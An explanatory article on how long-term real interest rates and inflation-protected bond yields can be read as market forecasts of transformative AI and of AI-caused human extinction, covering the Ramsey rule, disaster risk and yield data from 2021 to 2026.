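# Real interest rates and asset prices as market forecasts of transformative AI and extinction

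## What does it mean to read a forecast out of an interest rate?

The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation. It depends partly on what lenders expect of the future, so economists use it to infer forecasts. Since 2023, some have used it to ask whether investors expect artificial intelligence to transform the economy or wipe out humanity. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish opened that discussion in January 2023 with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that either prospect would give people less reason to save, and that scarcer savings would push long-term real rates far above where they stood. They concluded that investors either thought such AI unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or had made a very expensive mistake.

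### Prices and yields

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell on. The borrower promises certain payments on certain dates, and investors trade the promise at whatever price they agree on. The simplest kind, a zero-coupon bond, makes a single payment at the end. Suppose one pays $100 in ten years and sells today for $74.41. A buyer who keeps it to the end earns 3% a year, because $74.41 growing at 3% for ten years comes to $100. That 3% is the bond's yield. In general, if a bond pays one dollar in *h* years and costs *V* today, its yield is

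*y* = *V*^(−1/*h*) − 1.

Price and yield move in opposite directions. If buyers tomorrow will pay only $67.56 for the same bond, its yield has risen to 4%, although the promised $100 has not changed. Longer bonds react more. A rise in yield from 3% to 4% lowers the price of the ten-year bond by about 9% and the price of a 30-year one by about 25%.

Most government bonds also pay regular interest. In an example from the UK Debt Management Office's *About Gilts*, an investor holds £1,000 of the 1½% Treasury Gilt 2047 (a gilt is a British government bond). She receives £7.50 every January and July until 2047, and then the £1,000 itself. The yield of such a bond is the single annual rate at which its future payments, discounted to today, add up to its price.

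Comparing yields on bonds of different lengths helps show when investors expect something to happen. If ten-year zero-coupon bonds yield 3% and 30-year ones yield 4%, the implied rate for lending between year 10 and year 30, called a forward rate, is about 4.5% a year. If investors expected something dramatic in about twenty years, the 30-year yield could move while the five-year yield stayed the same, which is why the debate about AI is mostly about long bonds.

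### Taking out inflation

The yields so far are nominal, meaning they are measured in dollars. A lender who earns 5% in a year while prices rise by 3% can buy only about 2% more at the end, and that 2% is the real return. People deciding whether to save care about what their savings will buy, so the real rate matters here. The nominal rate is roughly the real rate plus expected inflation, but nobody observes expected inflation directly. Most research has estimated it with statistical models and subtracted it, and Chow and colleagues think most of the results are not very informative. Their main analysis instead uses bonds whose payments rise with prices.

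The American version is the Treasury Inflation-Protected Security, or TIPS. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the government has issued these bonds since 1997 and adjusts their principal, the sum on which it pays interest, in line with a consumer price index. On TreasuryDirect, its site for investors, the Treasury explains that every six months the holder receives half the fixed interest rate times the adjusted principal. A $1,000 TIPS with a 2% rate therefore pays about $10 at first. Once consumer prices have risen by 30%, the principal is $1,300 and the payment is $13. At maturity the holder gets the adjusted principal or the original one, whichever is larger.

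The U.S. Treasury sells TIPS for terms of 5, 10 or 30 years. Their fixed rate never goes below 0.125%, but their real yield can be negative, because buyers who want safety badly enough pay so much for the bond that they lock in a small loss of purchasing power. Britain began selling its equivalent, index-linked gilts, earlier, in 1981. According to the UK Debt Management Office, their interest and principal follow the Retail Prices Index with a lag. Because the two countries use different price indices, their real yields do not measure quite the same thing.

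Anyone can infer investors' inflation forecast, without a survey, by comparing the yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones (TIPS). Suppose ten-year ordinary bonds yield 4.2% and ten-year TIPS yield 1.9%. Both investments do equally well if inflation averages about 2.3% over the decade. An investor who expects 3% inflation should sell the ordinary bond and buy the TIPS, and such trades move the two prices until the gap between the yields roughly matches the inflation investors expect. Traders call this gap breakeven inflation, and central banks watch it routinely. Chow and colleagues propose using interest rates in the same way to infer what investors expect from AI.

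Even in the familiar case, the reading is rough. Investors may pay extra for protection against an inflation surprise, which widens the gap. TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasuries, so investors demand a higher yield on them. This liquidity premium narrows the gap. Long yields also include a term premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, warn that these premiums change over time and greatly complicate the use of real yields. They use four statistical models to estimate the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. All four remove the term premium, and some also remove the liquidity premium. They still call uncertainty about the right model a serious challenge.

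Chow and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use the raw yields anyway. That seems defensible because they ask whether rates are several percentage points too low for a world that expects transformative AI. It is much less defensible when the evidence is a movement of a tenth of a percentage point, because a change in a premium could easily be that large.

### Why a price is not a probability

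One formula covers all of these cases. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, set it out before they turn to their data:

*V* = E[*M* × *Y*].

Here *V* is today's price, *Y* is what the asset pays at some future date, and *M* is the discount factor. E is the expected value, found by multiplying *M* by *Y* in each possible state of the world, weighting each product by the probability of that state, and adding the results. The formula holds as long as nobody can get a chance of a payoff for free.

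The discount factor is the weight that today's investors put on one more unit of consumption in a particular future state. It is lower when they have to wait longer. It is also lower in states where they expect to be rich, because an extra $100 matters less to someone who has plenty. Suppose that next year brings either a boom or a slump, with equal probability:

| | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
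| Discount factor | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Price today of $1 paid only in that state | $0.40 | $0.55 |

A safe bond that pays $1 either way costs the sum, $0.95, and so yields about 5.3%. Now imagine an onlooker who sees only the prices and takes them for probabilities. He divides $0.40 by $0.95 and concludes that investors put the chance of a boom at 42%, when in fact they put it at 50%. The price of the boom contract is low partly because investors will not much need the money in a boom. (Economists call the 42% a risk-neutral probability, a slightly unfortunate name for a number that has the effect of risk built into it.)

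Inferring a belief from a price is harder than the example suggests, because an observer can't see the discount factors. A price of $0.40 fits a 50% chance with a discount factor of 0.80, but also an 80% chance with a factor of 0.50. Choosing between them requires a theory of how much people will value money in each state, so any probability of transformative AI that someone infers from bond prices depends partly on that theory.

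In the extreme case of extinction, Andrews and Farboodi assume that living investors place no value on payments that arrive when no humans are left, so the discount factor in that state is zero. Under that assumption, a contract that pays only after extinction is worthless whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%. The risk could then affect prices only through assets that pay out while people are alive, and whether it does is one of the main points in dispute.

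The formula also explains the focus on bonds. A safe bond pays the same in every state where anyone can collect, so its price depends on the discount factor alone. A share's price depends on both the discount factor and future profits, so a price change alone does not show which of the two has changed.

### What counts as transformative AI

The forum post used the term "transformative AI" for a loose cluster of ideas. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic paper that grew out of the post, defines the term more tightly. It starts from Holden Karnofsky's informal definition, AI that changes the course of humanity at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and splits it into two cases. Aligned transformative AI is technology that makes world output grow by more than 30% a year. Unaligned AI is technology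 that causes human extinction. "Aligned" means that the system pursues goals that match human values, which many AI researchers think will be hard to guarantee in machines more capable than people.

The 30% figure comes from Tom Davidson, who used it to define "explosive growth". It is about ten times the modern growth rate. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in less than three. Chow and colleagues call such numbers rough approximations, which is reasonable for something that has never happened.

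Many outcomes fall between the two cases, such as AI raising growth to 5% a year or causing a disaster that most people survive. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin called 5% growth astounding but said it would be hard to detect in interest rates. He thinks rates can rule out the extreme scenario on a short horizon. Even if he is right, investors could still expect AI to produce something like the boom of the late 1990s.

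Andrews and Farboodi define transformative AI differently, as any AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or the risk of extinction. Evidence that investors take transformative AI seriously in this sense doesn't necessarily mean that anyone expects 30% growth.

### Why ask investors?

The case for using prices as forecasts rests on the efficient market hypothesis. In the loose form that Chow and colleagues use, it holds that the price of a security already reflects all public information about it, so nobody should expect to profit systematically from trading it. The reasoning is that anyone who thinks a bond is too cheap will keep buying it until it no longer looks cheap. The hypothesis allows prices to be wrong. Chow and colleagues think the current price almost certainly is wrong, but that nobody knows in which direction.

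Chow and colleagues illustrate the idea with a story about Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, in the 1950s. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, he noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% while shares in producers of other candidate metals had stayed flat. He inferred that the bomb contained lithium, which was secret, and RAND suppressed his paper. But some people already knew the fact he inferred, and the price moved soon after the event. A forecast of the economy in 2050 differs on both counts, and Chow and colleagues list tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons as future work.

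The hypothesis is also hard to test because showing that a price is wrong requires a model of what the correct price would be. If the actual price differs from the model's, either investors or the model may be wrong. Eugene Fama pointed this out in 1970, and economists call it the joint hypothesis problem. Here, low real rates could mean that investors do not expect transformative AI, that they have overlooked it, or that the theory linking AI to interest rates is mistaken.

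Investors' forecasts are worth examining mainly because people who build or study AI disagree so much about when transformative AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues collected the forecasts available in 2023. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra compared trends in computing power with estimates of how much computing the human brain does. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, with a 10% chance that it would come before 2030 and a 20% chance that it would come after 2100. Two years later she moved the median to 2040. In a survey that put the same question about human-level machine intelligence to AI researchers and economists, the median date was before 2050 among the researchers and after 2070 among the economists.

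Those forecasts are old now, and some others have changed a lot. Andrews and Farboodi report that Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, has put the probability of human-level AI before 2040 above 95% since the autumn of 2023. The camps still disagree, though. In his 2026 interview, Halperin contrasted people in San Francisco, who are committing tens of billions of dollars because they believe another industrial revolution is close, with bond investors, whose prices don't reflect that belief.

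Forecasters distinguish an inside view, built from a detailed model of how AI might develop, from an outside view, based on some broader regularity. The outside view usually comes from similar past cases, but transformative AI has hardly any, so Chow and colleagues propose using market prices instead. Investors lose money when they are wrong, unlike survey respondents or Metaculus volunteers, and a forecaster can use the price without first deciding whose expertise to trust. Chow and colleagues consider this the best outside view available, but describe it as one of several models a forecaster should use. That modesty is appropriate, because having money at stake gives investors a reason to think about AI but does not guarantee that they have done so.

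### The debate since 2023

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned their post into a preliminary academic paper in November 2023 and have kept revising it. The latest version, from June 2026, is titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Readers of the original post had already begun to object to the part about extinction. In January 2025, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questioned whether one can treat economic growth as a single thing. A month later, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled how households would behave if their wealth when AI arrived determined how much of the automated labour they would control.

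Empirical work on AI news followed in July 2025, when Andrews and Farboodi released the first version of their study of bond yields around the launches of new AI models. They revised it a year later. Daniel Björkegren built on it by comparing models that anyone can download with models that companies keep closed. During 2026 several economists proposed mechanisms to explain how yields behave around AI news, among them Maresca in a second paper, Ricardo Caballero, and Howard Kung with Hanno Lustig and James Paron. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) looked for investors' expectations in company spending instead of bond prices. In August 2026 Christensen and Rudebusch compared AI launches with news about government budgets and monetary policy to see which could account for the rise in American real rates since 2020.

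## Why would expected growth or expected extinction raise real interest rates?

Someone who lends money gives up spending now to spend later. The interest she wants depends on how much she expects to need the money when it is repaid and how likely she is to be alive to spend it. Chow and colleagues base their argument on these two considerations, using a formula called the Ramsey rule.

### One saver's choice

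Suppose the saver consumes *c*₀ this year and expects to consume *c*₁ next year. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar to her is proportional to *c*^(−σ), where *c* is her consumption and σ is the strength of consumption smoothing. Doubling her consumption halves that value if σ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if σ is 2. She is also slightly impatient, so whatever she gets next year counts for *e*^(−ρ) of what it would count for today, which is a discount of about 1% if ρ is 1%.

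Lending a dollar now costs her *c*₀^(−σ). Next year she gets back *e*^*r* dollars, where *r* is the real interest rate (compounded continuously, to keep the algebra simple), and each of them is worth *e*^(−ρ) × *c*₁^(−σ) to her. As long as the gain exceeds the cost she will lend more. That lowers her consumption now and raises it later, and she stops when the two sides are equal:

*c*₀^(−σ) = *e*^(*r* − ρ) × *c*₁^(−σ).

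If her consumption grows at the rate *g*, then *c*₁ = *c*₀ × *e*^*g*. Putting that in and taking logarithms gives the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + σ*g*.

One person can change how much she saves without affecting the interest rate, but a whole population can't, because every loan needs a lender. If everyone learns that they will be far richer in ten years, they all want to spend some of the money early and hardly anyone wants to lend. The rate then rises until people are content to consume what the economy has available this year.

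In their forum post, Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 1%. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. No real rate in their data exceeds 5%.

How far the rate rises depends heavily on σ, and economists don't agree on its value. The academic paper, which uses σ for the inverse of the σ used here, reports that most calibrations put that inverse between 0.2 and 2. Those calibrations imply a σ between 0.5 and 5 in the notation used here, so 30% growth expected with certainty could imply a real rate anywhere from 16% to 151%. Even 16% is more than three times the highest rate in the paper's data.

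The *g* in the rule is average growth until the bond matures. Suppose investors were sure of 2% growth for twenty years and 30% for the next ten. Average growth over the 30 years would be about 11%, so with σ at 1 the 30-year rate would be about 12%, while the ten-year rate would stay at 3%. Long-term rates rise whether growth picks up gradually before advanced AI arrives or suddenly afterwards, as long as people are much richer by the time the bond matures.

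The rule applies only to long horizons. Over a year or two, wages and prices adjust slowly, so a central bank can push the real rate above the level the rule implies, which lowers growth. Although high real rates can go with high growth in the long run, they can therefore go with low growth in the short run, which is why Chow and colleagues look at bonds with maturities of ten years or more.

### Adding the chance of extinction

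Let *h* be the extinction hazard, the probability per year that humanity dies out. The saver now gets her money back with probability *e*^(−*h*), so the gain from lending shrinks by that factor. Going through the same steps gives

*r* = ρ + *h* + σ*g*.

A hazard of 1% a year adds one percentage point to the real rate, whatever the value of σ.

In the forum post's extreme example, you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will be the same as now. If the real rate is 0% and you borrow $10, you will repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to collect. You should borrow as much as you can, and so should everyone else who shares your view. You stop wanting to borrow only when the rate reaches 100%, where you would have to repay $20 on a $10 loan.

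The risk of ordinary death raises interest rates less than the risk of extinction does, because people who expect to die soon may still save for children who will outlive them. The effect of extinction risk depends on people acting on the danger when they decide how much to save. Whether an investor who foresees extinction can profit from trading on it is a separate question.

### When nobody is certain

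A rate of 31% requires investors to be certain that the economy will grow by 30% in every year of the bond's life. Suppose instead they think there is a probability *p* that an event before year *T* will make the bond's payment worthless to its holder. Extinction would do that, and so would abundance so great that one more unit of consumption hardly matters. Andrews and Farboodi model both as the arrival of a date after which nobody's welfare depends on the assets they own.

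In the states where the event has happened, the discount factor is zero. If nothing else changes, the price of a safe bond therefore falls by the fraction *p*, and the yield rises by

−ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

Take the ten-year bond from the previous section, which promises $100 and sells for $74.41 when the yield is 3%. If buyers come to believe in a 10% chance that the $100 will be worthless to them, they will pay only 90% of the old price, or $66.97. The yield is then about 4.1%. In continuously compounded percentage points, the formula gives these increases:

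| Probability of the event before the bond matures | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.05 | +0.35 |
| 50% | +6.9 | +2.3 |

The increase is smaller for the longer bond because both columns assume the same total probability, so the same proportional loss in price is spread over three times as many years. If the hazard is constant, the probability of the event grows with the length of the bond, and the formula gives *h* at every maturity. An investor who saw a 50% chance of the event in the next ten years and none afterwards would want 6.9 extra percentage points on the ten-year bond and 2.3 on the 30-year one.

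This simple formula comes close to the results of the fuller model in the forum post. In that model, transformative AI has some probability of arriving each year, and its arrival brings an 85% chance of 30% growth and a 15% chance of extinction. Chow and colleagues calculate that a 50% chance of arrival within five years, with the same yearly probability after that, would add 13.0 points to the 30-year real rate. If the 50% chance is spread over ten years instead, the increase is 6.5 points. These assumptions imply a 98% and an 87.5% chance of arrival within 30 years, respectively, for which the formula gives increases of 13.9 and 6.9 points. The formula's estimates are slightly higher mainly because it treats money as worthless from the moment AI arrives, whereas people would still have some use for it in the first years of a boom.

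### Why the rise is so far below 31%

Putting the average of the possible growth rates into the Ramsey rule can overstate long-term interest rates. If investors see an even chance of 2% and 30% growth, the 30-year yield would be 5.3%, but applying the rule to their average expected growth of 16% would give 17%.

A bond's price is the average of what its payment is worth in each scenario, weighted by probability. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a dollar due in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today if growth stays at 2%, and about a hundredth of a cent if growth is 30%. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the bond is worth just over 20 cents, almost all of it from the 2% scenario, and its yield is 5.3%. A boom with a 50% probability can lower the bond's price by at most half, however large the boom is. For the 30-year yield to rise from 3% to 31%, investors would have to be about 99.98% sure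 of the boom.

The table below works out four sets of beliefs on the same assumptions. The booms begin immediately.

| What investors believe | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Even chance of 2% or 30% growth | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Even chance of 2% growth or extinction before the bond matures | 9.9% | 5.3% |
| 30% growth for certain | 31% | 31% |

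The two middle rows are almost the same. There is a small gap at ten years, because people still have a little use for another dollar after a decade of 30% growth, but it is gone by thirty years. The forum post's fuller model gives similar results. In its baseline case, the 30-year rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be aligned and 6.3% if AI is certain to kill everyone.

An observer could infer from a very high long-term rate that investors expect a drastic change, but not whether they expect it to be good. To estimate a probability of extinction from the rate, the observer would have to use other evidence to judge how much of the increase came from expected growth.

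### Disasters that people survive

People often use "catastrophic risk" to mean anything from a severe depression to the end of humanity. The distinction matters for interest rates because a catastrophe that people survive usually lowers the safe rate.

If consumption collapses but governments still pay their debts, the survivors are poor and value each dollar far more than they did before. People who expect such a disaster have a strong reason to buy bonds that will pay out during it, and their demand raises bond prices and lowers yields. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, used this idea to explain why safe interest rates are so low. He based his disaster probabilities on the sharp contractions of the twentieth century, especially those of the two world wars and the Great Depression. He thought the same mechanism might explain why expected real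 rates in the United States were low during major wars.

The saver's condition gives the size of the effect. If each year brings a probability *q* that consumption drops by a fraction *b*, then a dollar that arrives in the disaster is worth (1 − *b*)^(−σ) times as much as usual, and the safe real rate falls by approximately

*q* × [(1 − *b*)^(−σ) − 1].

If there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that cuts consumption by 40%, and σ is 3, a dollar in the disaster is worth 1/0.6³, or about 4.6, times its usual value. This risk lowers the safe rate by about 3.6 percentage points. With σ at 1, it lowers the rate by only about 0.7 points, so the disaster risk reduces the rate by an uncertain amount. A 1% yearly risk of extinction, by contrast, raises the safe rate by one point.

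The effects of different AI risks on the real rate could therefore cancel out. With σ at 3, a roughly 0.28% yearly chance of a 40% disaster offsets a 1% extinction hazard, so investors who were seriously worried about both could leave the real rate unchanged. Reading a low real rate as evidence that investors see little danger of extinction assumes that they are not also preparing for lesser catastrophes. That assumption is hard to defend for AI, since many of the scenarios people worry about fall short of extinction.

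Surveys of researchers do not separate extinction from disempowerment either. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace, in which the median respondent put a 10% chance on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Disempowerment would lower the safe rate if the survivors were poor and could still collect on their bonds, but would raise it, much as extinction does, if nobody honoured the bonds. The 10% figure alone therefore doesn't imply a particular interest rate.

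The disaster calculation is for a bond that pays in full. If the government partly defaults in the disaster, the safe rate in the example with σ at 3 still falls as long as the government pays more than about 22 cents of each dollar it promised. Below that, the extra yield investors want to cover the default is larger than the yield they will give up for the protection, so the rate rises.

Chow and colleagues also note that economists usually study rare disasters to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. The risk of a disaster helps explain this gap because a disaster ruins shares while the bonds keep paying. Extinction reduces the return on both to −100%, so the risk of extinction doesn't help explain it.

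### Ordinary uncertainty

Precautionary saving works through milder risks too. Someone who isn't sure how much she will have to spend next year puts a bit aside in case things go badly, because a dollar is worth more to her in a bad year than in a good one. If growth varies from year to year in a roughly bell-shaped way (strictly, if consumption growth is lognormal), the Ramsey rule becomes

*r* = ρ + σ*g* − ½σ² × Var,

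where Var is the variance of yearly growth. An extinction hazard would add *h* as before. In a calm economy the last term is tiny. If growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the term lowers the rate by 0.02 points when σ is 1 and by 0.18 when σ is 3. AI might make the future far less predictable than that. With σ at 3, an increase in the standard deviation from 2 points to about 8.4 would cancel the effect of one extra point of expected growth.

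Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate lowers long-term interest rates more than year-to-year swings of the same size do. In the formula, good and bad years tend to offset each other over time, but an error in investors' estimate of long-run growth compounds for as long as the bond lasts. In the simplified model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the precautionary term for this kind of uncertainty grows in proportion to the horizon. If σ is 2 and investors' uncertainty about long-run growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point and applies from the start, it lowers the ten-year rate by about 0.2 points and the 30-year rate by about 0.6. Year-to-year swings of the same size would lower each rate by about 0.02 points.

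A risky boom can still raise real rates. Chow and colleagues point out that if news raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none, the real rate must rise, however uncertain the boom is. That is why an even chance of 30% growth raised the yields in the table above. Precautionary saving can lower rates overall only if AI makes some futures worse for savers, for example by threatening their wages.

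### Firms' demand for capital

The calculations so far take the path of consumption as given. But an economy can change that path by consuming less now to build more factories and data centres, or by consuming more now and letting existing ones wear out. Firms' investment decisions therefore give a second reason why expected growth could raise interest rates.

If managers learn that future technology will make machines more productive, they expect a higher return on new equipment and want to buy more of it. They borrow or raise money to pay for it, and their competition for a limited supply of savings pushes the real rate up. Households may postpone some of their spending to earn that high return. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which also treats low interest rates as evidence against early transformative AI, gives profitable investment as one reason to expect high rates.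 It predicts high rates whether AI is beneficial or deadly.

Andrews and Farboodi call this the investment-demand channel and mention that several writers have recently expected AI news to raise rates through it. However, firms can't easily undo a large investment, so they may wait if they hear that much better technology is coming but don't know what it will look like. Raj Chetty showed in 2007 that good news about future productivity could lower interest rates, because firms that postpone investment need less money today.

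A danger that would destroy machines and everyone who uses them gives firms no reason to buy more machines, so expected extinction can raise rates only by lowering saving. The increase may also take time to appear. In the textbook growth model with capital, people who learn of an extinction hazard immediately consume more and invest less. Their consumption then grows more slowly, so σ*g* falls while *h* rises, and the short-term real rate hardly moves at first. The rate climbs by the full amount of *h* only as the stock of machines shrinks and the remaining ones earn more. Chow and colleagues hold the path of consumption fixed for simplicity, so for a constant hazard, their one-for-one increase is best read as the eventual rise in rates. A long bond issued today would show only part of it.

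### How widely the result holds

A formula derived from a single saver may not hold in a more realistic economy, so Chow and colleagues check the result in the three main classes of model that economists use to study interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that the 2026 version of the paper still concludes that either rapid growth or an existential threat would raise long-term real rates.

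The first class is the one used so far, in which a single representative household stands for everyone, so the household's risk of death is the same as the risk of extinction.

In models with incomplete markets, people cannot fully insure themselves against misfortunes such as losing a job, so they save as a precaution. In the simplest case, which the paper takes from Iván Werning, this lowers the real rate by a fixed amount, and an extra point of growth raises the rate by as much as it would with full insurance. If some people's incomes swing with the economy much more than others' do, the effect of growth depends partly on which household is keenest to save and how strongly its income follows national income. With those two things held fixed, higher future consumption still raises the rate.

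In the third class, overlapping-generations models, people of different ages live at the same time, and the young save for old age. In a simple version with σ equal to 1, the real rate is ρ + *g* plus a term that depends on population growth and capital's share of income. Here too, an extra percentage point of productivity growth raises the rate by one point.

The extra terms in the second and third classes change the level of the rate but not its response to growth or mortality, so the simple Ramsey rule may predict changes reasonably well even if it gets the level wrong. Chow and colleagues cite a model in which the prospect of growth or extinction affects rates even though consumers ignore the future, because financial markets are forward-looking. If markets ignored the future too, rates would not change until the event occurred.

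Maresca (2025) reaches a similar prediction from a different starting point, a model of household wealth and the control of automated labour. In this model, interest rates rise well before transformative AI exists because people expect it.

Chow and colleagues find that expected extinction raises real interest rates in every class of model they consider. Expected growth does so only if it makes an extra unit of consumption less valuable to savers. That condition can fail, for instance, if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', because a boom that lifts everyone equally would give nobody a reason to save less.

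## How low are long-term real rates, and what probability do they imply?

By this reasoning, an investor who gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving within ten years should want several extra percentage points of yield on a 30-year bond. Bond buyers were not demanding this when Chow and colleagues published their post in January 2023. The American 30-year real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year index-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, which means that a buyer who lent £100 would get back about £30 in 2021 purchasing power after 50 years. Austria's 100-year bond, which gives no protection against inflation, yielded less than 3%.

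Those figures are now several years old, and real yields have climbed a long way since.

### Real yields from 2021 to 2026

| | US 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| November 2021 (monthly average) | −0.44% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| October 2023 (monthly average) | 2.48% |
| September 2024 (monthly average) | 1.93% |
| August 2025 (monthly average) | 2.60% |
| May 2026 (monthly average) | 2.73% |
| 4 August 2026 | 2.96% |
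| 23 November 2026 | 3.19% |

The monthly averages come from the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, which was lowest in November 2021. For 4 August 2026, the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026) also gives 2.40% for ten-year TIPS and 2.75% for 20-year TIPS. The November figure comes from *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German investment site that quotes the data provider Trading Economics. The article puts the ten-year yield on the same day at 2.78%.

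Real yields at Treasury auctions followed the same path. In August 2026 the government sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest for that term since October 2001, according to Enna's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The Treasury stopped issuing 30-year TIPS soon after the 2001 auction and resumed in February 2010. Ten-year TIPS sold at a real yield of 1.843% in November 2025, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025). *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that they sold at 2.903% a year later, the highest since July 2002.

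British real yields are no longer negative either. The UK Debt Management Office's *Syndicated Re-opening of £4.25 Billion of 1¾% Index-linked Treasury Gilt 2038* (2025) gives a real yield of 1.83% for a sale in November 2025. A gilt due in 2035 later sold at a real yield of 1.725%, up from 1.515% at its previous sale, according to Newsquawk's *The UK sells GBP 1.5bln 1.125% 2035 I/L Gilt*. Both bonds have much shorter terms than the 50-year one of 2021. The yield on the ordinary 30-year gilt reached 6.05% in October 2026, the highest since early 1998, according to Cyprus Mail's *British long-term borrowing costs hit fresh multi-decade high on oil price surge* (2026). That yield includes compensation for inflation, so if investors expected 3% inflation over the 30 years, they would expect to earn about 3% in real terms.

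Long-term real yields are no longer low in absolute terms. FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed*, which averages the yields of all TIPS with more than ten years to run, was 3.96% in 2000, fell to −0.31% in 2021 and was back up to 2.45% in 2025. The 30-year yield in November 2026 is higher than any yearly average in that series since 2001. It is still low compared with what the Ramsey rule predicts if investors expect transformative AI soon, and Chow and colleagues' argument always depended on that comparison.

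### What the 2023 post inferred

To estimate the real interest rate that someone who expects transformative AI soon should predict, Chow and colleagues put Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast into their model. They smoothed it into a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052, or about a 63% chance within 30 years. They took a 15% chance that AI causes extinction from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund active in 2022, and assumed growth of 1.8% a year until AI arrives.

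With no prospect of AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8% at every horizon. With Cotra's probabilities, the 30-year rate is 5.9%, about three percentage points higher. The simple formula from the previous section gives an increase of 3.3 points for a 63% chance. If the model also includes a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053, which Chow and colleagues consider unrealistically high, the increase is still 2.1 points.

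They then scaled the probabilities up and down, using the chance of arrival by 2043 as a benchmark. That chance is about 45% in Cotra's forecast.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2043 | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 1.1 points |
| 45% | 3 points |

They concluded that investors did not expect AI as early as Cotra did. They thought investors were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of AI within ten years, because even a 50% chance of it would have added the 6.5 points mentioned in the previous section.

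The model's rate without AI was 2.8%, but the actual rate was 1.6%, so the model was 1.2 points too high. Chow and colleagues explain that simple models of this kind are known to overstate real rates, partly because they leave out precautionary saving. They therefore ask readers to ignore the level and look at the three-point difference between the model's rates with and without AI. That is reasonable, but it lowers the rate we should expect if markets anticipated transformative AI. If the model is 1.2 points too high with or without AI, investors who shared Cotra's view would have wanted about 4.7%, not 5.9%. At the end of 2022, the yield was 3.1 points below 4.7%. By November 2026, that gap had halved.

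Chow and colleagues drew two possible conclusions from the low rates of 2022. Investors might be right, in which case transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years and people who expect it sooner should move their forecasts later. Or investors might be badly underestimating how soon it will come. People who believe this could bet on rising rates, and philanthropists could borrow cheaply and spend the money now, for instance on AI safety. Chow and colleagues leaned towards later dates because they thought market efficiency was a reasonable starting assumption, but they estimated that if the market was wrong, traders could make at least $1 trillion in Treasury bonds alone.

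Real rates have risen since January 2023, so a bet on higher rates was right about the direction. The rise is only weak evidence about which conclusion was correct, because rates can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The same exercise with newer forecasts

The simplest way to update Cotra's forecast is to keep her yearly probabilities and start the 30-year window in 2027. More of the window then falls in the period with a 4% yearly chance, assuming that yearly chance continues after 2052, and the total chance rises to about 66%. By the simple formula, that would add 3.6 percentage points to the 30-year real rate.

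Many forecasters have moved much further than that. Andrews and Farboodi report that Metaculus has put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95% since the autumn of 2023. If human-level AI counts as transformative in Chow and colleagues' sense, a 95% chance that it arrives before a 30-year bond matures would add ten points to the model's 2.8% real rate, bringing it to about 13%. Investors who believed this would hardly have bought TIPS at 3.19%.

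But human-level AI might cause neither 30% annual growth nor human extinction. Someone could accept the Metaculus forecast and still see only an even chance that such AI leads to either outcome before the bond matures. The probability of either outcome is then about 48%, which raises the yield by 2.1 percentage points. If the yield without AI would have been 2.8%, the total is 4.9%, well above the actual yield. If it would have been 1%, about what 30-year TIPS yielded in the late 2010s, the total is 3.1%, almost exactly the yield of November 2026. Whether these beliefs about AI appear consistent with the market therefore depends on what the yield would have been without AI.

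### Turning a yield into a probability

One can also run the calculation backwards. Let *y* be the yield investors actually get on a bond that matures in *T* years, and let *r*₀ be the yield it would have if they gave transformative AI no chance at all. Rearranging the formula for the rise in yield gives

*p* = 1 − *e*^(−*T*(*y* − *r*₀)),

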